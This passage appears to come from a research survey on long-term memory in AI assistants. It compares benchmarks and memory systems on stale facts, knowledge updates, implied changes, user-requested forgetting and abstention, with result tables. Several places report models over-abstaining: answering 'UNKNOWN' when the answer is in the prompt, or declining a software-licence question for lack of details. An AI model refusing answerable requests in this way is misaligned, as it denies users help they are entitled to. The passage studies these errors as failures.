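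Hu and colleagues join the pairs into texts of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens and feed them to each system in pieces. Answering a single-hop question takes one fact, while a multi-hop question takes several, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse died. The table shows accuracy on the longest texts. All the systems that use retrieval relied on GPT-4o-mini to read the retrieved text and answer.

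| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full context | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, latest 128,000 tokens | 60% | 5% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 54% | 5% |
| BM25 keyword search | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, latest 128,000 tokens | 45% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 18% | 2% |
| Zep | 7% | 3% |

The scores for Mem0 and Zep probably understate how well they would do in a conversation. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave both systems text in 4,096-token pieces, instead of the 512-token pieces used for most other systems on this task. At the density of the 6,000-token version, each 4,096-token piece holds about 300 facts, far more than a person would state in one message.

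Both models can do the task when the text is short. On the 6,000-token version, GPT-4o answered 92% of the single-hop questions correctly and o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered 100%. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o still scored 88%, but o4-mini dropped to 61%.

### More text, fewer right answers

These scores don't show whether a system missed the newer statement or found it and ignored it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using the 6,000-token single-hop version, which has 455 statements and 100 questions. For 74 of the questions, the text contains an older statement that conflicts with the newest one.

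They used a keyword search to rank the statements, added the best matches until they reached a token limit, and put those back in their original order. They gave the result to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and checked what it had received. At every limit, the text included the newest statement for all 100 questions and the older statement for all 74 questions that had one.

| Token limit | Average number of statements | All questions | With an older conflicting statement | Without one |
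|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.2 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 8.6 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 | 17.0 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 | 33.6 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

Retrieving more text therefore made the answers worse, even though the search always found the right statement. The old value was also in the retrieved text from the start, so the extra text seems to have made an already difficult choice harder for the model.

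Between the smallest and largest limits, 14 of the model's answers changed from correct to incorrect, and one changed from incorrect to correct. In ten of the 14, the model switched to another specific answer. For example, it answered France for the citizenship of the director Cédric Klapisch, although the newer statement gave Malaysia. In the other four, it replied "UNKNOWN" even though the answer was in the prompt, which is over-abstention.

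A second experiment kept the amount of text fixed. For each of the 74 questions with a conflict, Poikarayil and colleagues gave each model the newest statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. After the replacement, the two models gave 50 wrong answers in total, all of them the obsolete value.

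The prompt for this experiment required an answer. With an earlier prompt that encouraged "UNKNOWN", Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer to 34 of the 74 questions even when the obsolete statement was absent, and to 38 when it was present. Letting a model abstain can therefore prevent some stale answers but also cause many needless refusals, at least in a model this small.

In a test on the 32,000-token version, accuracy was again higher with less text, at 69% with the 64-token limit and 58% with the 512-token limit. All 18 answers that went from right to wrong switched to the old value.

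The main weakness of these experiments is that the old values are usually true in the real world. For example, one newer statement replaces Paris with Harare as the capital of France. Without any of the statements, Qwen2.5-7B gave the benchmark's expected answer to none of the 74 conflict questions, but to 19 of the other 26. It may therefore have preferred "Paris" because it had learned that answer in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. No model has learned in training how often a particular user sees Dr. Smith, so models may be less likely to repeat old facts about users.

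### Old values that come back

A model can repeat an old value even when nothing outside the text favors it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with variables whose values change repeatedly among unrelated lines of text. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when nothing had changed, but it got worse as old values accumulated, even though the text stayed the same length. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an earlier value of the right variable.

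They also wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. In 600 of these, the user mentions an old preference again and says that it is over, for example by describing visual learning as an earlier preference that is "no longer current". Each of these dialogues had two versions with the same messages, but this reminder came 20 to 32 messages before the question in one and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other. The question asked for the latest explicit update.

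| Reader | Old value given, early reminder | Old value given, late reminder | Correct, early reminder | Correct, late reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 36.7% | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

Moving the reminder closer to the question more than doubled how often the small model gave the old value, even though the reminder labelled that value as out of date. GPT-4o never gave the old value in this test. In its few errors, it gave a different preference, such as a type of music when the question was about meals.

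The wording still matters. In another comparison, the user repeated the old value near the end without labelling it as out of date, and Qwen2.5-7B answered with that value 84.8% of the time. When the user labelled it as past, the rate fell to 25.5%. Part of the drop is reasonable, because an unlabelled mention could mean that the user had changed back. When the question asked for the most recent explicit update, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.7%, but Qwen's fell from 12.3% to 7.3%.

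Guo and colleagues then looked for the current value inside the models by training a probe, a simple program that predicts the value from a model's internal numbers just before the model answers. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. With the labels shuffled, the averages for Qwen and a Llama model were 3.2% to 6.4%. The current value had reached the end of the model's computation, but the model didn't use it.

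Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. In a simplified model with one layer, the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value has attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

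where $T$ sets how strongly differences in score count. With equal scores, the current value wins half the time against one old value but only a quarter of the time against three. Each extra old value adds to the bottom of the fraction, so the current value can lose without its own score changing. Real models have many layers, but the formula does fit the finding that errors increase with the number of old values.

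Shifting attention towards the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%. A plain reminder of the current value, placed just before the question, raised Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 65.4% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 16.5% to 99.3%. Both methods need a program that has already worked out which value is current. A memory system that knows the current value could state it directly instead of leaving a small reader model to compare dates.

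Stronger reader models make these errors much less often. With 256 old values for a single item, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. Recent models still struggled when each change depended on earlier ones. On warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's replies reached the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when they were given the final state directly. Few chat users have histories like those logs. When a change is stated plainly, choosing between old and new values is mostly a problem for small models, which many memory papers use to save money.

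### Sorting out changes before the question

If a small reader is given both the old and new values and often picks the wrong one, the software could try to separate them earlier. MINDSET does this without a language model. It keeps every original message and groups related ones into versioned records. It can add a new message to an existing record as support, start a new version that replaces the old one, create a parallel record for a different situation, or start an unrelated record. In the Delhi example, the move to Mumbai creates a new version, while the family visits create a parallel record.

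The program calculates a cost for each possible action $a$ as a weighted sum of five penalties:

$$E(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, p_i(a)$$

The penalties $p_i$ measure how poorly the message fits the record, any contradiction left unresolved, damage to an established record, clutter from too many records, and inconsistency within a record or between the action and the evidence. The program adds the message to the existing record unless another action has a lower total penalty by a set margin. Dutta and colleagues chose the weights $w_i$ by hand, using 300 LoCoMo questions.

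Dutta and colleagues then ran MINDSET with the same settings on all 78 LongMemEval update questions. It got 54 right (69.2%), against 50 (64.1%) for vector retrieval, which searches the original messages by meaning. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite graded the answers. For their LoCoMo experiments, they used GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and Gemma-4-31B as readers.

A lead of four questions is weak evidence that tracking versions helps. MINDSET also reorders its search results with an extra model, which vector retrieval doesn't do, so the gain may come from better search. On an ordinary processor, MINDSET averaged 33.1 seconds to retrieve material for a question, compared with 4.2 seconds for vector retrieval.

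The "long context" method in the same test got 18 of 78 questions right (23.1%). Despite its name, it kept only the last 20,000 bytes of each history, or roughly 5,000 of about 115,000 tokens, so it must often have left out the evidence. When Gemini 3 Pro read the full histories, it got 74 of the 78 right.

One of MINDSET's safeguards could also make it keep an outdated fact. The program treats a strong contradiction as an exception until it recurs or comes with wording that signals a change, so that a stray remark doesn't displace an established fact. But LongMemEval's users often reveal new facts in passing. If a user says only that they see Dr. Smith every week, nothing signals a change, so the program could keep the earlier "every two weeks" as the current version. The new message would still be searchable, but the reader would have to detect it.

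### The case for removing old values

The strongest reason to remove old values is that a memory full of them can be worse than no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves contradicted memories into an archive, where normal searches don't find them. The paper tests the system on sequences of 160 tasks in which a working tool stops working, and on sequences in which a user's preferences change. The table shows success rates in the phase when the old information was wrong.

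| Memory | Tool changes | Preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 83.7% |
| Append-only | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Their reasoning fits in one inequality. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the search returns a stale value, $\eta$ the chance that the system then follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the memories that are still correct. Append-only memory does worse than none when

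$$\xi\eta > b$$

These tests used fixed programs instead of a language model to make decisions, so they show the harm when a system acts on stale memories, not how often a real assistant would do so. In the preference test, the latest feedback already determined the answer, and over all phases TEPA did no better than a system with no memory. TEPA also had reliable labels for what each memory was about, and corrupting 20% of them cut its success in the tool test from 95.0% to 77.7%.

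In the MemoryAgentBench part of the study, a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered the questions. On the 6,000-token single-hop version, append-only memory scored 58.3%, while both TEPA and simple overwriting scored 89.0%. Overwriting can therefore work as well as a more elaborate archive when the text states each new value directly. But on the 262,000-token version, append-only memory scored 35.0% and TEPA scored zero. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues attribute TEPA's failure to the difficulty of selecting material from such a long text.

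### The case for keeping them

Removing outdated statements only helps if the software can tell which ones are outdated. Vinayaka tested this with 530 artificial questions, each with about ten stored statements. When the outdated statements were perfectly labeled, leaving them out raised accuracy by 17.5 points for GPT-4o-mini, 20.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Vinayaka then replaced some of the labels at random on 204 of the questions. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini's score as the reader changed from the 62.3% it got when given every statement without labels.

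| Labels still correct | Leave out "outdated" statements | Keep all statements, with labels | Needed current fact left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 points | +15.7 points | 0% |
| 89.4% | +10.8 | +9.3 | 5.4% |
| 83.2% | +7.4 | +5.4 | 9.3% |
| 73.7% | +1.5 | −2.0 | 16.7% |
| 61.2% | −9.8 | −11.8 | 25.5% |
| 54.7% | −12.3 | −11.8 | 27.9% |

Keeping everything and labeling it was an unsafe compromise, because wrong labels led the reader to wrong answers. If a developer can't check the labels, plain dated statements are safer.

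Labelling errors do more harm when they remove current facts than when they leave stale ones in. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader and an error rate of 20%, filtering still gained 18.0 points when the errors left stale facts in, but only 4.7 points when they removed current ones. At 40%, the results were a gain of 10.7 points and a loss of 3.3. A reader given both values can still choose the right one, but if the software has removed the current value, the reader can only abstain, guess or give the old one.

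Overall label accuracy is a poor guide to whether filtering will help, for the same reason. In the random-error test, filtering helped GPT-4o-mini when more than about 76% of the labels were correct, but the rule-based program's labels were 81.2% correct and didn't help that model. Vinayaka recommends testing a sample of similar questions with and without filtering, and filtering only if it does better. Across all the error levels, this approach scored 65.5% on new questions, compared with 64.1% for always filtering and 56.9% for never filtering. The statements came from templates, so the 76% threshold may be different for real conversations.

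Fortunate Recall also relies on labels, and its results suggest that simple ones provide much of the benefit. The full system sorts facts into eleven categories, such as health, hobbies and finances, with separate rules for each. Mullick and Tüzün replaced these categories with generic rules and found no clear change in correct answers (a difference of 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 2.7). But fabrication was less common with the categories, occurring on 12.0% of questions compared with 24.2% without them.

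*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) separates storing a fact from using it, which many systems treat as a single decision. A record of a former employer can mislead the assistant when the user asks where they work now, but it is the right answer when they ask about their previous job, so the assistant can keep the record and leave it out of some answers. In the paper's tests, a version that forgot nothing did worst, and a version that forgot without considering the question did second worst. Together with Vinayaka's results, this favours keeping the dated originals and choosing for each question which values the reader sees, so that a wrong choice affects one answer and leaves the record intact.

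That approach is not enough when a user asks the assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested such requests and found that no system met all the requirements more than 1.5% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the memory systems Mem0, LightMem and SimpleMem had retention rates above 87% but forgetting scores below 25%. LangMem scored higher on forgetting with Luna, at 37.9%, but preserved only 20.0% of what it should have kept. Full-context reading had the best overall score with Luna, probably because the model only had to follow an instruction not to use the information. The text stays in the history, so the user doesn't get the deletion they asked for.

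## When a fact expires and nothing replaces it

A user can say that a fact is no longer true without saying what replaced it. Suppose a user tells the assistant they live in Boston, later says "I have moved out of Boston", and never mentions a new address. If they then ask "Where do I live?", the assistant has to treat Boston as out of date, as in a knowledge update, and admit that it doesn't know where they live now, as in abstention.

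| Reply | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Boston" | Wrong: a stale value |
| "Cambridge" | Wrong: a fabrication |
| "You have never told me where you live" | Abstains, but misdescribes the history |
| "I don't know" | True, but withholds what the history does hold |
| "You moved out of Boston, but you haven't said where you live now" | **Right** |

A benchmark that tests updating and abstention in separate categories can miss this case. LongMemEval's update questions have a new value as the answer, and its abstention questions have false premises. An assistant could do well on both by giving the latest value on record and abstaining only if nothing on record concerns the subject. It would answer the Boston question with "Boston", because the record does concern the user's home and Boston is the only city in it. Memora comes closer to testing this case because its changes include deletions.

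This case is also difficult for memory software. It can't overwrite the old value because there is no new one. Deleting the old record prevents the stale answer, but the assistant can then say only that it has no record of where the user lives. Keeping both the original statement and the cancellation allows the best reply, but the cancellation repeats the word "Boston", and Guo and colleagues found that such a late reminder can lead a small model back to the old value.

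### Facts that end without an announcement

People often don't say that a fact has ended. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 cases in which a later message only implies the change. In the main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should take the injury into account.

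Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. Let $v_o(a)$ be the value of an attribute $a$, such as the user's way of commuting, that an earlier message supports. A later message $m_n$ is in conflict with it if

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

which means that the later message, together with common knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, rules out the old value. A second condition is that no message since the first has explicitly cancelled that value. The benchmark therefore excludes statements such as "I moved out of Seattle", and the Boston example would not qualify.

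Half of the cases concern a single attribute. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, which implies a new home city. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life makes a fact about another part outdated, as the broken leg does. These cases are closer to the Boston example because the new value is often unknown. The assistant can infer that the user isn't cycling, but not how they now get to work.

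Language models wrote the pairs of statements from a list of 104 attributes, and one of those models rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious. The researchers then reviewed and edited the cases. They placed each statement in its own conversation and added filler from LongMemEval, for a total of 50 sessions and about 152,000 tokens. Because some changes are temporary, such as a leg injury, they dated each question within the period when the change should still apply.

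Some of the inferences are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drives it indoors. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a long holiday would also explain it.

### Knowing about a change and acting on it

Each case has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that mentions neither the old fact nor the new event. The table gives the share of questions each system got right. All memory systems used GPT-4o-mini as the reader model.

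| System | Asked directly: same attribute | Asked directly: related attribute | Old fact assumed: same attribute | Old fact assumed: related attribute | Ordinary request: same attribute | Ordinary request: related attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full context | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, full context | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
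| GPT-5.4, full context | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, some filler removed | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| CUPMEM | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Most systems did far worse when the question assumed the old fact than when it asked about that fact directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always detected that a fact about the same attribute had ended, but when a question assumed the old fact, it usually answered as if that fact were still true. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because the question is the latest statement about the user's cycling and could imply that the leg has healed.

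On the direct question, the LLM judge must fail a reply that claims ignorance, so a bare "I don't know" scores the same as a stale answer. On the ordinary request, it must fail advice that is too generic. The scores therefore don't separate replies that repeated the old fact from those that were only unhelpful. In a check of 240 replies, the judge agreed with people on 95.8% and was stricter than they were in eight of the ten disagreements.

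Chao and colleagues found that missing evidence explained only some of LightMem's errors. For the two kinds of question about the old fact, its search returned the newer evidence 77.5% of the time. Even with that evidence, the system failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those that assumed the old fact. The problem began when the new message arrived. LightMem's search for related memories found the old fact in 60.5% of cases, but the system classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

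In one case, a user who had lived in Seattle mentioned settling into a new place in Austin. LightMem correctly answered that the user had moved. But for a request for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the search ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth, and the reader gave advice about Seattle.

### Preferences after a life event

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, found a similar weakness with preferences. Their simulated users talk to an assistant for six months, and life events change the users' preferences without the users saying so. One user likes Socratic discussion but, after becoming a chief executive, prefers direct frameworks. Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies. One fits the current preference and, if that preference has changed, another usually fits the old one.

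Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the old preference more often than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. The very low scores are partly due to how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so the reply a model would pick without the history is rarely the right one.

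In another test, two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history, so irrelevant text wasn't the problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Providing only the turns found by a search made every model less accurate, because the conversation about the event never mentions the new preference.

It isn't clear that an assistant should make these inferences, since someone who becomes a chief executive may still enjoy Socratic discussion. Li and colleagues asked 160 people to rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of the 470 events, two to five of six related preferences shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that assumed a large change after every event would usually be wrong. Some histories show the new preference in later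 conversations, which makes those questions fairer. But none of the five options lets a model say that the preference may have changed, or ask the user whether it has.

### Deciding which facts have ended

CUPMEM, the last system in the *STALE* table, is Chao and colleagues' own. When a new message arrives, it decides which stored facts have expired, before anyone asks a question. It also looks beyond facts on the same subject, so news about the user's health prompts a check of their travel routines. For each old fact, a language model decides whether to keep it, retire it, replace it or mark it as unresolved.

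If the old value is no longer safe to use and there is no reliable new one, CUPMEM records the current value as unknown. This suits the Boston example, because the old address stays in the history but the reader can't treat it as current. Before answering, the system also checks whether the question depends on a fact it has retired.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on questions that assumed the old fact. CUPMEM did much worse on ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it just by reading the history. CUPMEM also cost about $0.37 per case, against $0.02 for LightMem, and depends on a fixed list of ten areas of life. Its developers also wrote the benchmark, though they say they drew up the list independently of the test cases.

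Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested CUPMEM and their own system, also called TRACE, on the cases in which one change ends a fact about something else. They adapted these cases to a setting where an AI agent leaves a team of five and, when it returns, has to work out which of its memories it can still use. The system first scans for later events that might undermine an older memory. It then checks each suspected pair of event and memory, and withholds any memory it finds invalid. In the main run with Qwen3.5-122B, the scan proposed 5,610 pairs and the second check accepted 385.

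One case shows why withholding an outdated memory can help. A user says they are always asleep by 10:30 p.m., and later describes an evening shift at a bookstore that gets them home at around 12:30 or 1 a.m. Their landlord then offers $100 off the rent if they lock the courtyard gate at exactly 10:15 every night, and the user asks whether to sign. A comparison system that kept both memories identified that the bedtime had changed, and did not guarantee the old bedtime when a question assumed it. But its advice about the gate covered safety outdoors at night and didn't mention the shift. TRACE had withheld the old bedtime, and its reader advised against signing because the user would probably be at work.

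The table compares TRACE with the best of five simpler methods for each reader model. The last two columns count a case only if the system answered all three of its questions correctly.

| Reader model | Best simpler method, all questions | TRACE, all questions | Best simpler method, whole cases | TRACE, whole cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% | 18.0% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
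| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% | 11.6% | 42.9% |

The reader model made at least as much difference as the memory method. Gemini 3 Flash with a simple method beat the 46.0% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on these cases in Chao and colleagues' test. This suggests that the low scores in *STALE* depend partly on the set-up. It doesn't show that the smaller model is better at these cases, because the two tests used different judges and supplied the history differently.

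One of the simpler methods was Xiong and colleagues' reconstruction of MemStrata, the system that answered 74 of LongMemEval's 78 update questions correctly. With Qwen3.5-122B, the reconstruction scored 28.7% here. The two tests used different reader models as well as different versions of the system, but the gap suggests that a high update score doesn't necessarily mean a system handles implied changes well. Improving how a system handles implied changes doesn't necessarily help with stated ones either, since TRACE brought no consistent gain on Memora, where users state their changes.

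In a smaller comparison on 60 cases, CUPMEM scored 80.6% and TRACE scored 58.9%. CUPMEM used about two million tokens per case, four times as many as TRACE and about nine times as many as the simpler methods. It handled 75.0% of the ordinary requests correctly, up from 43.0% on this type of case in the original test. The smaller comparison used Qwen3.5-122B as the reader instead of GPT-4o-mini, so the original reader probably caused part of CUPMEM's earlier trouble with such requests.

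Xiong and colleagues also describe two of TRACE's failures. One user used to prefer familiar places but had begun exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. TRACE didn't detect that the old preference had ended and still relied on it when the user asked about a rigid six-hour tour. Another user had stopped carrying devices and worked on whatever tablet was available. TRACE withheld the old habit and supplied the new one, but when the user asked about a software licence tied to a single machine, the reader declined to recommend anything because it lacked details about the user's finances and software. This was over-abstention, because the history contained a good reason not to buy.

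### Letting memories fade

Some facts expire simply because time passes. "I had a bagel for breakfast" is out of date the next day, while "I work as a teacher" may hold for years. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) compared six earlier benchmarks, including LongMemEval, LoCoMo and Memora, and found that none tests this kind of expiry.

Their memory system doesn't store text. It writes each fact into a small set of extra weights attached to a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by training those weights for a chosen number of steps, $d$. More steps leave a stronger trace. The weights are divided into columns, and each column $B_i$ fades at its own rate as $\Delta t$ days pass:

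$$B_i \leftarrow B_i\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_i}$$

A small controller network sets $d$ and the lifespan $\tau_i$ for each fact. With the shortest lifespan, 25 days, about 5% of the trace remains after 75 days. With the longest, 20,000 days, about 98% remains after a year.

A second set of weights reads the traces. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained it on facts written at different strengths, with the target answer

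$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} \text{"Unknown"} & \text{with probability } p_{\text{unk}}(d) \\ \text{the correct value} & \text{with probability } 1 - p_{\text{unk}}(d) \end{cases}$$

The probability $p_{\text{unk}}(d)$ falls as $d$ rises and reaches zero for the strongest traces. For an empty location, the target is always "Unknown". If the probability falls too early, the model learns to answer from traces too weak to hold the right value, and fabricates. If it falls too late, the model abstains even on facts it has stored well.

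The tests cover simulated users over two to four years. Some questions come while a fact is valid and others after it has expired, when the right answer is "Unknown". The table shows results for lasting facts, such as a profession, and for short-lived ones, such as today's lunch. The overall score also covers three other types of fact and gives all five equal weight.

| System | Lasting: recalled while valid | Lasting: "Unknown" after expiry | Short-lived: recalled while valid | Short-lived: "Unknown" after expiry | Overall |
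|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact written at the same strength (80 steps) | 85% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Simple retrieval, 1.7B reader | 22% | 76% | 26% | 84% | 50% |
| Retrieval with a 122B model managing the store | 44% | 65% | 94% | 22% | 53% |
| Fading memory | 34% | 78% | 83% | 35% | 56% |
| Retrieval with true lifespans supplied, 122B reader | 86% | 77% | 100% | 75% | 82% |

The first two systems have the same overall score, but one almost never abstains, while the other abstains on most questions whether or not the fact is still valid. The fading memory is more balanced, but its overall lead is small. Ordinary stored text combined with the true lifespan of every fact produced by far the best result, but no real assistant has those lifespans. Predicting how long a fact will last therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than making it fade. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh estimate that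 a fact's wording can explain at most about 36% of the variation in how stable facts are. The same hobby or job may be permanent for one person and temporary for another.

Recall of lasting facts was poor in the fading memory because facts share columns. Writing a short-lived fact to the same column as an older, lasting one makes the older one fade faster too. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh gave lasting facts their own columns and retrained the controller, recall of those facts rose from 34% to 75%, but correct abstention after they expired fell from 78% to 27%.

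A faded trace also leaves no record of why the fact is missing. The model answers "Unknown" both for a fact that has expired and for one the user never mentioned. With such a memory, the model could avoid giving the old address for the person who left Boston, but it couldn't report that they had moved out.

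## Whether a good refusal score shows skill or an empty memory

A program that stores nothing and answers every question with "I don't know" would get all 30 of LongMemEval's abstention questions right, while the memory systems compared earlier got between 27 and 29. Real memory systems lose some of the information they receive, and every lost fact leaves the reader model with less material to build a wrong answer from. A high abstention score can therefore come from a reader model that judges evidence well or from a memory that supplies little of it.

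Zhou and colleagues came close to running the empty program when they skipped the search in a BEAM-100K test and gave the reader only the relevant material. An abstention question has no relevant material, so the reader received a line saying there were no relevant memories. It then got full marks on all 40 abstention questions with each of the nine memories, from HyperMem, the least accurate overall, to MemoryBank, the most accurate.

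With a real search and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the best abstention scores on the same 40 questions were 61.2% for raw-history retrieval and 76.2% for an explicit memory system. The reader, Qwen3-30B, abstains reliably when it has nothing to read but starts to fail when the search returns something. *EvalMem* requires its judge to name retrieval as the root cause of this pattern, in which the reader refuses with ideal evidence but fabricates with the real search results.

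### BEAM's ten abilities

Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, introduced BEAM, a benchmark with 2,000 questions and 100 conversations, each about 100,000 to 10 million tokens long. They objected that most earlier benchmarks build a long history by joining short, unrelated sessions, which makes the relevant part easy to separate from the rest. In BEAM, each conversation follows one invented user through a single storyline, such as buying a first rental property. Language models write a dated plan, then the user's messages, then the assistant's replies. The longest conversations use ten linked plans. People then choose the valid questions.

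Every conversation has two questions for each of ten abilities. Three of the ten matter most here, and the property investor's story gives an example of each:

- **Abstention:** the user asks what advice Manuel gave about management companies at an investors' meetup, and the history doesn't contain any.
- **Knowledge update:** the user's starting capital was $50,000 and is now $60,000.
- **Contradiction resolution:** the user has said that they never attended a property webinar or meetup, and has also described attending a webinar. The assistant should mention both statements and ask which is correct.

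In the contradiction questions, the history contradicts itself and the question is neutral, whereas in MemTrace's false-premise questions, the user's question contradicts the history.

One published example shows how hard it is to test the abilities separately. A question labeled as information extraction asks how much the user said they had set aside as initial capital. The expected answer is $50,000, so an assistant that had correctly updated the amount to $60,000 could fail.

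A program that always refused to answer would average about 0.10 on BEAM, because it would succeed at only one of the ten abilities tested, abstention. At 10 million tokens, Llama-4-Maverick averaged 0.104 when it read as much of the latest conversation as fit in its context window. Gemini-2.0-flash averaged 0.122 in the same test, and 0.075 of that came from abstention.

### The same reader with three memories

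Tavakoli and colleagues tested four reader models, each with three kinds of memory: the full context, plain retrieval of the five most similar exchanges, and their own system, LIGHT. LIGHT combines retrieved exchanges with the most recent ones and with running notes that a model filters for relevance to the question. The table gives the scores at 1 million tokens, and a perfect score is 1.

| Reader model | Abstention: full context | Abstention: retrieval | Abstention: LIGHT | Updates: full context | Updates: retrieval | Updates: LIGHT |
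|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.342 | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.064 | 0.378 | 0.357 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.221 | 0.742 | 0.435 | 0.164 | 0.342 | 0.414 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.642 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.107 | 0.278 | 0.264 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.492 | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.150 | 0.342 | 0.392 |

Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that all methods are strongest on abstention and weakest on contradictions. Contradiction scores were 0.05 or less for every reader and memory at this length. But the claim about abstention fits plain retrieval better than the other set-ups. With the full context, Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.489 on recalling details and 0.221 on abstaining.

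If abstention depended only on the reader model, the three abstention scores in each row would be about equal. Llama-4-Maverick's score more than tripled between full context and retrieval. Different instructions could explain part of that jump, but retrieval and LIGHT used the same answering prompt and still scored 0.742 and 0.435. The increments between scores at this length are consistent with 70 abstention questions, so the gap is about 21 questions, too large to attribute to chance. The released judge's fault with correct refusals wouldn't explain the gap either, since both set-ups used the same judge.

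This undermines the practical case for leaving abstention out of memory tests, which was that unanswerable questions would add the same amount to every system's score. A developer who swaps one memory for another can change how often the same reader fabricates. The size of that change depends heavily on the reader. Gemini-2.0-flash varied by only 0.108 across the three memories, so the choice of memory would matter much less to a developer using it.

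The results don't show that plain retrieval is a better memory, though. With Llama-4-Maverick, LIGHT scored higher than plain retrieval on updates and recalling details, but lower on abstention. This would be expected if a memory that supplies more useful material also gives the model more to build fabrications from.

A further experiment supports that reading. With Qwen2.5-32B as the reader, Tavakoli and colleagues removed LIGHT's parts one at a time.

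| Length | Abstention: LIGHT | Abstention: no retrieval | Details recalled: LIGHT | Details recalled: no retrieval | Updates: LIGHT | Updates: no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.479 | 0.329 | 0.362 | 0.237 |
| 500,000 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.506 | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.192 |
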